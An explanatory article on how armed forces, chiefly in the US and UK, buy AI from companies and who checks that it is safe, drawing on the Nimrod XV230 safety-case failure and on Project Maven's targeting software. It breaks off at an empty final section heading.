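# Military outsourcing of AI development and safety assurance to private companies

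## How armed forces buy AI and who checks that it works

Armed forces buy most of their advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. They use it to sift drone footage, draft documents, recommend targets and steer uncrewed craft. They also increasingly rely on companies for some or all of the checks on whether it is safe for those uses. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

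This checking is called assurance, which means the evidence and judgment that a system is safe, secure and fit for a stated use. The stated use matters because a model that summarizes maintenance logs well may be very bad at telling an ambulance from a troop carrier, and testing it on the logs provides no evidence of how well it identifies vehicles.

### Four jobs

Every military AI system involves four jobs. Someone builds the system, someone tests it by running trials and recording the results, and someone judges whether the trials were realistic and the results good enough for the intended use. Because trials can't remove all the risk, someone must also accept the remaining risk and sign for it.

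A government can do most of this work itself or hire companies for it, in almost any combination. It can buy a finished model and test it on its own ranges, or write its own software and pay a contractor to try to break it. The decision to accept the risk is harder to outsource, because a company can advise, give a warranty or refuse to sell, but it cannot order soldiers to depend on its product. The officer who gives that order usually relies on evidence that other people produced. If the builder also ran the tests and wrote the summary, the officer has little to go on except trust in the builder.

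### From requirement to fielding

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026), a defense acquisition professional and a software engineering researcher, followed a fictional program named Targeting AI through the Pentagon's planning rules. The tool combines optical imagery, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator, who makes the decision. It has to run on hardware near the front, often with a poor connection or none.

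To acquire such a tool, a military service first writes a requirement stating what its analysts cannot do now and what the tool would have to do for them. A program office then takes charge, under a program manager and a lead engineer, with specialists in testing, cybersecurity and contracting. On the software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon prescribes for software-heavy purchases, the office writes acquisition, test and cybersecurity strategies before development begins in earnest. It signs a contract with a company, which builds the tool.

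Developmental testing takes place while a system is being built, so that design faults can be found while they are still cheap to fix. Contractors and government staff share the work, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress. Some program offices run their own trials, while others review data from the contractor. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sets the policy for this stage.

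The tool also needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network. A government official examines its cyber defenses and decides whether the risk of an intrusion or a data leak is tolerable. The authorization does not show that the tool recommends the right targets.

The U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users, together with the evaluation of the results. Government testers conduct it, and each military department has its own operational testing organization. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent testing authority, oversees these organizations. It has faced deep staff cuts since May 2025.

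Congress requires major weapon programs to be tested independently of the companies that build them. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, testing cannot start until the director of DOT&E approves the plan in writing. Employees of the company that makes the system may not help conduct the test, and a contractor that helped develop it may not help set the criteria for data collection or evaluation. Simulation alone does not count as operational testing. The congressional defense committees must receive the director's report exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it before the Pentagon can make its final decision to go beyond a small first production run.

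Even these safeguards have gaps. Company employees may take part in the test to the extent that the Pentagon plans to have them operate, maintain or support the system in combat. This exception could be wide for AI tools that need the maker's engineers close by. The program under test also pays for the testing. A more important gap is that the safeguards cover only major programs. A modestly priced software tool may never qualify as one, and then the tester's independence from the maker depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change or waive.

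At the end of the sequence an official whom the rules call the decision authority accepts the program's risk, and units receive the tool.

The military has a serious complaint that all this takes too long. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. AI companies replace their best models within months. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He listed testing, certification and authorizations to operate among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. In a speech that month, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department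 SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

GAO's auditors doubt that testing causes most of the delay in Pentagon programs. They say that programs start with optimistic assumptions and that testing exposes existing problems. They also criticize the Pentagon for involving testers late, a criticism that both people who want speed and people who want safety could accept.

The White House has since put more weight on testing, at least in its written policy. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, President Trump made assurance one of four pillars of policy and ordered "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the language as a departure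 from the administration's earlier guidance. But in the same memorandum Trump also told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and program managers with deadlines will have to decide which barriers are unnecessary.

The rules that apply also depend on whether a system counts as a national security system. The legal definition, as reproduced by NIST, the US standards institute, covers information systems whose use involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems that are critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission and those that handle information under special secrecy procedures. Under the U.S. Code, the term includes systems that a contractor runs for an agency. It excludes routine administration such as payroll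 and personnel management, so the same language model can fall under one set of rules when it drafts leave forms and another when it helps plan a strike. In June the White House gave officials 90 days to write a policy governing AI in national security systems, consistent where appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies.

### What the contract leaves out

The Pentagon can buy an AI tool in three main ways: through ordinary procurement, as a commercial item, or through an "other transaction" agreement. Congress created this last type of contract for research and prototypes and exempted it from most procurement rules. The choice affects what the seller must disclose and what the Pentagon may later inspect.

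| Contract form | Certified cost data | Competition | Rights to data and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | Mandatory above a price threshold, with exemptions | Full and open by default | Standard clauses, which depend largely on who paid for development |
| Commercial-item purchase | Exempt | Usual, often under simplified procedures | The seller's normal license, unless the parties agree on more |
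| Other transaction agreement | Exempt | Outside the regular rules; a prototype can go into production without a new open contest | Open to negotiation |

Certified cost data are figures that the seller has verified as accurate, complete and current, and the government can cut the price if they were not. Congress first required sellers to provide these data in 1962, after a series of overcharging scandals, but has since narrowed the requirement considerably. For defense contracts signed after June 30, 2026, the threshold above which it applies rises from $2.5 million to $10 million, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The same act calls on the Pentagon to exempt "nontraditional" defense contractors, including all small businesses, according to another law firm, Haynes Boone. Contracting officers must now prefer commercial products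 and support any other choice with market research, GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* reports.

A product counts as "commercial" if it is "of a type" that the public or ordinary businesses use, even when the military version has no civilian buyers. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) cites two products that the government has classed as commercial: Maven Smart System, the data company Palantir's tool for analyzing sensor data and managing missions, which the Army licenses, and underwater drones that the weapons firm Anduril supplies to the Navy. Anduril says it builds the drones from off-the-shelf parts. Toh and Gledhill doubt that systems adapted to handle classified information or carry weapons could be sold to the public, and they seem right on that narrow point.

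Supporters of the looser rules argue that a software company cannot sensibly certify the cost of intangible investments such as training and software development, and that the paperwork keeps newcomers away. Toh and Gledhill answer that firms track those costs anyway. They also cite GAO figures showing that spending under other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024.

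Safety assurance depends on contract terms about testing and access, not on cost data, and no type of contract guarantees those terms. The statute on operational testing applies to major programs under any type of contract. For other programs, much depends on what the program office asked for. The Army's augmented-reality headset shows how testing can fall short. Microsoft developed it under an other transaction agreement that Toh and Gledhill put at $22 billion. Four years after the award, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials still had not defined the minimum level of user acceptance the headset had to reach, so testers had no standard for deciding whether it had failed.

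### Why AI strains the process

To compare with Targeting AI, Lugo and Davis also imagined an ordinary flight-planning program that computes a route from aircraft data, weather and airspace limits using known logic. Testers can check that logic, replay representative missions and rerun the same checks after each change. Lugo and Davis found the existing rules generally adequate for this program.

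A trained model has no such list of rules to check. Its behavior comes from patterns in its training data and can shift with light, weather or an enemy's new camouflage. Officials in the Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledge in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging. The evidence is therefore statistical. If a tool makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 1 percent in conditions like those of the trials.

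It therefore matters who chooses the test data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI, distinguishes training data, tuning data, a test set that developers and testers share, and an independent test set that testers withhold from developers. The independent set must not overlap with the others and must include unfamiliar examples.

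Updates cause a different problem, because test results describe the version tested, and the strategy that Hegseth signed in January calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The manual requires program managers to set criteria for when a fielded system must be retested. NSPM-11 also requires that no company be able to materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Approval is a weaker safeguard than a new test, since an office can approve an update without testing it.

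Under the manual, testers should work with program managers to secure contractual access to the training data and the model, including its weights, the learned numbers that allow whoever holds them to run and alter the model. Companies that sell access to closed models commonly withhold both the data and the weights. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI, question whether the military can get the data it needs to do due diligence on proprietary systems. A buyer without access can still observe what the model does but will struggle to find out why. It also cannot easily confirm that a test example was not in the training data unless its own staff made the example and kept it secret.

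The Pentagon's main manual for operational testing of AI, as issued in December 2024, also excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, until test procedures for it mature. The exclusion covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, yet three million staff are due to get these models under the January strategy.

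The other rules seem to make up for this only in part. Lugo and Davis checked five areas of guidance for Targeting AI. They rated the guidance on testing "explicit", but only when a program office also consults supplementary documents from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which buys AI and advises on testing it. They rated the guidance on data, cybersecurity and traceability, later updates, and human oversight "partial". One gap they describe is that if the tool picked a wrong target, the program office might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software exploit, poisoned training data or a compromised model. A single analyst did the rating, on an imaginary program and from planning documents alone, so real offices may do better or worse than their instructions suggest.

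### Who answers when it goes wrong

Accountability has three parts, and an arrangement can easily have one without the others. The first is a duty to give an explanation, with evidence, to a person entitled to demand it. The second is a power to sanction, by dismissal, prosecution or the loss of a contract. The third is a duty to compensate those who suffer harm.

DOT&E's reports to Congress serve the duty to explain, but they carry no penalties by themselves. NSPM-11 goes further. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that AI use complies with privacy and civil liberties law, and it directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. It offers no compensation, since its closing provisions state that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

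Finding out who is responsible in a particular purchase requires answering four questions. The first is who built the system, who tested it, and whether they were the same people or were paid by the same source. The second is who could see the evidence, including the raw results and training data as well as the summary. The third is who could say no. A tester can withhold a favorable report, a commander can decline to use the tool, and a supplier can refuse a use or withdraw its service, though NSPM-11 directs agencies to prevent this last possibility for systems on which missions depend. The fourth is who pays for the harm, if anyone does.

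## The Nimrod safety case, an earlier failure of outsourced assurance

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) maritime reconnaissance aircraft, was flying a routine mission over Helmand province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refueling, the crew got two almost simultaneous warnings, one of them for fire in the bomb bay. They sent a mayday and turned toward Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. It was the largest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War, according to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013).

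The aircraft dated from the 1960s and its loss had nothing to do with AI, but the Ministry of Defence had paid for much the same kind of assurance that armed forces now want for AI systems. The manufacturer had analyzed the aircraft's hazards, a second company had endorsed the work, and a ministry team had accepted it. After the crash, the government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), took two years and is an unusually blunt account of how outsourced assurance can fail.

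### The fire

Investigators had little evidence because nearby enemy forces cut short the search of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. From photographs and recovered recording equipment, an RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably caught fire on a hot duct, which carried engine air through a bay next to a fuel tank. Haddon-Cave agreed in his executive summary, which a training company has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, and he had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling in the air, with a leaking coupling as the next most likely source. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the pipes ran at about 400 degrees and the bay had no fire suppression system.

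The danger had built up over two decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refueling in about 1989. Both firms were forerunners of BAE Systems, so when the ministry hired BAE Systems to look for hazards, it was asking the company to find fault with its predecessors' designs.

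### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers usually start by listing hazards, the ways the system could hurt someone. For each hazard, they estimate its likelihood and severity, identify what controls it, and cite evidence that the control works. The hazard stays open until they have done this. Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If it isn't, the owner must change the aircraft, restrict its use or ground it.

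An honest entry for the bay on XV230 would have recorded that fuel could get in, that a duct running through the bay was hot enough to ignite it, and that the bay had no means of putting out a fire. Someone would then have had to propose a fix or justify doing nothing.

The manufacturer usually has to supply much of the evidence. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, explains that safety cases exist partly because developers know more about their products than regulators do. A safety case makes the developer write down its reasoning so that others can challenge it, and it is of little use unless someone does.

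British regulations made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. Engineers can build a safety case for a new aircraft as they design it, but the Nimrod had been in service for more than thirty years, so they had to build its safety case long after its design was finished.

### What each party knew

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser.

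BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, so the percentages cannot be added. Hazard H73, which concerned the hot duct, was in both.

Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the task was complete and "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazards" that remained. The entries for many of these hazards contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

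The project team and QinetiQ did not know the scale of the gap, but could have found out. The team had BAE Systems' reports but did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who had been inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The people who flew and serviced the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had no part in this process, and very few knew that a safety case existed.

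In his 2017 speech to a nuclear industry conference, Haddon-Cave said the safety case was "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturers and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. His original findings are more precise about who did what, and more uncomfortable for the ministry. After the handover, the project team assessed the outstanding risks itself, and its staff classed H73 as "Tolerable".

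### Why nobody caught it

Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. But a long record is evidence of safety only under the conditions in which the aircraft built it up, and those conditions had changed. The permanent refueling equipment was added late, the fleet flew harder from the late 1990s over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and the parts were aging. The record was also worse than people remembered. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished. Haddon-Cave criticized the fleet's managers for failing to monitor trends in the leaks, in a chapter of the review posted by UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association.

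Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod safety case had become a box-ticking exercise because those involved already believed the aircraft was safe, and he saw the same fault in military safety cases generally. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. In some firms, secretaries had prepared them. Auditors tended to check whether staff had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. He was also wary of the large diagrams used to lay out safety arguments, because engineers put the claim that the system is safe in the top box and use everything below to support it.

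QinetiQ was independent in the sense that it had not built the Nimrod. But it worked for the project team, which was responsible for finishing the job, and it never clarified its own role. The team failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", but he did not claim that it signed off the case in return for its fee. An adviser that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid awkward questions, though carelessness would explain the unread reports just as well.

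The project team should have caught the failures of both companies, but it gave the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision and did not follow its own safety plan. In Haddon-Cave's words, it "outsourced its thinking". Years of budget cuts contributed to this. After a defense review in 1998, the ministry's logistics organization had to reduce its costs by 20 percent in five years. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a summary by the consultancy Aerossurance, lists the loss of technical skills and the treatment of airworthiness as a part-time duty among the organizational causes. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that people had once needed to master airworthiness, but that by 2004 anyone hoping for promotion had to master the budget instead.

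BAE Systems hid the gaps, but a competent official who read the reports could have found them, and government officials decided to call the fatal hazard tolerable. The evidence therefore does not show that the ministry should never have hired a company for the job. Outsourcing did its damage by letting officials believe that someone else had done the thinking, just as the ministry was losing the people who could have checked it.

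### The responses and the new authority

BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, accepted "full responsibility for these failings" and apologized "unreservedly", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. It also told reporters that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the same organization's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The company's doubt was reasonable about the fuel, since Haddon-Cave could only rank three possible sources by likelihood and disagreed with the coroner about them. The case for the hot duct was much firmer, and British air accident investigators and the US Air Force Safety Center both confirmed the Board of Inquiry's main conclusions. Doubt about the fuel does not excuse what happened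 at the handover. Haddon-Cave wrote that BAE Systems had been "a company in denial" throughout his review, according to a press report archived as News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

QinetiQ asked for time to study the report and promised to learn from it. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009), Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth apologized on behalf of the ministry and the RAF.

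Haddon-Cave criticized ten people by name, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Three were from BAE Systems, three from the project team and two from QinetiQ, and two had run the ministry's logistics organization. Few purchases are explained this fully, and this one was explained only after 14 deaths and a two-year inquiry.

Haddon-Cave also made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. The most important was for an independent authority over military airworthiness, which became the Military Aviation Authority. He wanted safety policy, regulation, auditing and enforcement to be independent of the people who operate the aircraft. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) summarizes the speech to the House of Commons in which Ainsworth covered the authority's creation.

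He also wanted to take the writing of safety cases back from industry. Each type of aircraft would have a single short "Risk Case". The regulator would own it and write it with the armed services, and crews and maintainers would have a major role. He chose the new name to remind everyone that the job was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

The new name did not last. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC*, still covers air system "safety cases", though it has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. The authority sets rules for these cases and provides a framework for assuring them, so much of the work is back in government, but it is less clear how much of the writing is. In 2013 Haddon-Cave said the authority was well on the way to becoming a world-class organization, though he was judging the results of his own plan. By then he also accepted that some outsourcing would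 continue. He advised writing rigorous contracts and remaining an "intelligent customer", one that understands what it is buying well enough to challenge the seller.

### The current rules for military AI

The British rules for military AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. JSP 936 relies on two defense standards for safety. Def Stan 00-056 covers safety management for whole systems. Def Stan 00-055 covers software, but the only type of AI it deals with so far is machine learning. Staff must include an AI component's hazards in the safety case for the system that contains it.

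Suppliers produce much of the safety evidence. For a safety-related product, the ministry's teams must require suppliers to provide evidence for the safety argument and show that they have suitable people, processes and experience. Suppliers must also explain why any third-party software does not undermine confidence in the product. The origin of all training and test data must be documented.

The ministry keeps the final judgment. AI it buys must meet the same level of confidence as AI it builds, and its teams may have to do extra assurance themselves if the supplier's evidence falls short. Officials rate the ethical risk of each use. The lowest-risk uses stay within the service or agency concerned, while the riskiest go up to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board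 must submit a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check.

The independent assessor's role is the weakest part of the scheme. Developers must hold back verification data so that a separate team can check the model, but JSP 936 does not require that team to come from outside the supplier. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have independent ethics assurance, which makes it optional. JSP 936 also gives no role to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government.

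Some of the Nimrod's lessons are easy to recognize in the ministry's rules for AI. Users must now take part in developing and testing a system, which the crews and engineers at Kinloss never did. The ministry acknowledges that it had no set competency profiles for AI roles when it issued JSP 936. Where its own staff lack the skills, outside organizations must supervise them and help them learn. This is sensible, but it means the ministry will get some of the expertise it needs to judge outside organizations from such organizations themselves.

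In its cover note to JSP 936, the ministry calls the document in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", with many of the supporting tools still in development. The second part, a toolkit for assessing risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's laboratory. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the requirements and describes practical difficulties in applying them. However, every major organization in the ministry had appointed its senior officer by the time of a 2025 progress report, according to UK Defence Journal. The Nimrod project also had its posts filled, so the appointments alone are weak evidence that anyone reads what suppliers send.

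### From aircraft to AI

Military buyers of AI could make almost the same mistake as was made with the Nimrod, by assuming that a familiar product must be safe. Millions of office workers may use a commercial model without trouble, but that record, like the record of an aircraft that has flown for 30 years, comes from particular conditions. When the Ministry of Defence buys a civilian robotic or autonomous system that contains AI, its staff must identify how military conditions differ and test for any loss of performance. As with the Nimrod, the ministry also needs an adviser who reads the reports and a seller who discloses what it has not finished.

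However, a competent engineer could have found the Nimrod's fatal flaw by looking at the bay, and nobody can inspect a trained model that way. The ministry accepts in JSP 936 that it may be impossible to explain how a machine learning system reached an individual decision, and that engineers often cannot trace a system's requirements to what the model does. An intelligent customer for AI therefore needs trials, preferably its own, as well as careful reading. The RAF also had the aircraft in its hangars and could open a panel without BAE Systems' permission. With AI, access depends on the contract, and under JSP 936 contracts only "should consider" access to data and algorithms. That makes Haddon-Cave's remedy of bringing the safety case in-house much harder to apply.

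Haddon-Cave complained of documents that sat on shelves while aircraft aged. Companies replace AI models so quickly that a safety case that took four years to write would be out of date by the time it was finished. Under JSP 936, staff must test both old and new behavior after an update, so the supplier and the ministry must keep producing evidence for as long as the system is in use.

Failures may also be harder to notice. Nobody could miss the loss of XV230, but a plausible wrong answer from a language model can mislead an officer without anyone finding out. The people at risk may differ too. Sir Clive Loader, a senior RAF commander, argued after the crash that any review of the safety case had to involve air and ground crews, partly because they had the greatest personal interest in safety. With a tool that recommends targets, the people with the most to lose from a mistake may be civilians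 on the ground. JSP 936 requires the ministry to identify them and assess the effects on them, but they will have no part in deciding whether a risk is tolerable.

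## Project Maven and the reasons for buying AI from companies

The Pentagon's main software for finding and proposing targets grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon launched the project in 2017 because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. The project's staff wanted AI that could detect, label and track objects and people in the video.

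Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its work on military AI, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The project continued, and Palantir soon took over as the main industry partner. Google later returned to military AI. When the Pentagon opened its own chatbot site in December 2025, the first model on it was Google's Gemini.

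Palantir's product, Maven Smart System, combines intelligence, maps and troop data on one screen. Commanders now use it for planning and logistics as well as targeting. The name "Maven" also covers other AI work, including models that recognize targets in imagery and pass their results to Palantir's software.

### A prototype becomes permanent

Army Contracting Command awarded Palantir a five-year production contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024. The contract database HigherGov, which reproduces the official announcements, lists it as a sole-source award that followed a successful prototype under an other transaction agreement. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit by $795 million to $1.275 billion, for orders up to May 2029, and officials cited growing demand. Actual commitments were much lower. In September 2025, HigherGov listed them as $293 million in one place and $329 million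 in another. The trade publication Defense Daily reports a separate contract worth almost $100 million for Maven user licenses, support and hardware.

In a memo dated March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. The trade news site DefenseScoop obtained the memo and reported on it in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services.

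Public statements don't make clear whether officials met the deadline, but the budget and the number of users are growing. The request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, according to CSIS. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves.

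Feinberg also moved oversight of the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery, to CDAO. He gave the Pentagon's research and engineering office the job of authorizing the system to operate. In the same memo, he told the head of that office, Emil Michael, to write a plan for accelerating CJADC2. The same office must therefore both advance the technology and decide whether its cyber risks are acceptable.

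NATO bought its own version of Maven on March 25, 2025. Its procurement agency, NCIA, says in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the purchase took only six months from outlining the requirement, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. A representative of NATO's military headquarters told the defense publisher Janes that the allies had agreed to buy the system without competition and that nine member countries were already using Maven.

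### From sensor data to a proposed target

The software takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting CSIS cites. Much of the equipment that produces this data uses its own format, and analysts used to carry results from one system to another, sometimes as printouts.

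Computer-vision models search the images for things they have learned to recognize, such as vehicles. A yellow box appears around each detection on the user's screen, and a human analyst is supposed to check the label. The detection also appears on a shared map with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. A user who thinks the object is worth striking can select it as a target. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, using criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can pick one, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

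Most of these details come from public demonstrations, so units in the field may work differently. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. But the software influences which targets those humans consider. An analyst can reject a wrong yellow box but may never notice a vehicle the model missed. The Brennan Center also warns that operators may defer too readily to recommendations they are supposed to verify.

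Other companies' vision models can send detections into Maven. Palantir also connects other companies' large language models to Maven through a layer it calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. The language models let users ask questions in plain English, search uploaded documents or look for patterns in thousands of detections over time. For the language model, Maven initially used Anthropic's Claude, because it was the first frontier model on classified networks, but the Pentagon has since moved Maven to other suppliers after a dispute over contract terms.

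A bad recommendation could come from a faulty sensor, one supplier's vision model, another's language model, or the Palantir software that connects them. Testing each part separately would not show how they behave together.

### What the performance figures measure

The most striking public evidence on Maven comes from 2023 and 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. CSIS quotes an assessment that a cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom. The saving in staff would be large even if the comparison were off by a factor of five. But the assessment compares an exercise with a real war two decades earlier, and it cannot separate Maven's contribution from improvements in sensors, networks and computers since then.

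Newer figures come from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials claim more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, has claimed 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. Planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. The number of targets a force can hit also depends on its aircraft and munitions, so these totals cannot show how much of the speed came from Maven.

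An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Nobody can check those figures without knowing what the official counted.

None of these numbers measures accuracy. To learn how often the yellow boxes are right, testers would have to compare the labels with what the images actually showed, in dust and snow as well as clear weather, and preferably have human analysts label the same images. The officials who gave the wartime totals offered no such comparison. The totals also leave out harm to civilians, which matters even more after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

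### Testing the reasons for buying

Officials and analysts give several reasons for buying AI instead of building it, and Maven's history supports some much better than others.

The most convincing reason is the commercial lead in research. Bowne (2023) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, that companies fund and advance most AI for civilian uses, while earlier military technologies grew out of security needs and federal money. That explains why the language models in Maven come from companies, but it explains less about why the platform does. Maven's main achievement is to combine data from systems that could not easily exchange it, which depends more on patient engineering and access to military data than on frontier research.

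One argument for buying AI from companies is that civil-service pay cannot compete with theirs, so the government cannot hire enough people to build such systems. This is plausible, but Maven offers only indirect evidence for it. The Pentagon turned to another company after Google left, which could reflect a shortage of skilled staff or simply a preference for buying. The government did have some technical responsibility, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was in charge of producing computer-vision models after 2022. Low pay would also keep out the people needed to judge what companies deliver. Britain's Ministry of Defence lacked such people for the Nimrod aircraft, and hiring a company did not solve the problem.

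Training a frontier model takes huge data centers, and a military that buys a finished model shares the cost with civilian customers. However, Mazol said that the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers, so it needs secure computers even if it buys models. He wants Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program with government-owned data centers run by contractors. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists the request as $46 billion over several years, about 36 times the ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract. If Congress funds the program, a lack of computers will be a weaker reason to buy models, but the Pentagon would still need people who could train them.

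Companies can supply AI quickly. In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), an analyst at the British defense think tank called NATO's six-month purchase "insane by defence standards". But NATO saved time by buying an existing system without holding a competition. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Maven succeeded "because it has very little structure", and doubted that it would have grown so quickly if it had become a program of record earlier. If she is right, the permanent status that Feinberg ordered for Maven could slow the spread he wants.

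Political ties cannot explain most of Maven's history. The Pentagon started the project in President Trump's first term, gave Palantir the production contract under President Biden and raised the contract's ceiling in Trump's second term. Politics explains the recent push for speed better than it explains the original decision to buy. Critics still suspect political favoritism, and the ties deserve scrutiny. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed to the close relationship between Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, and the vice president. The Brennan Center objects that industry leaders are gaining influence over the rules for buying and testing products in which they have a financial stake.

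### An Air Force chatbot and its commercial successor

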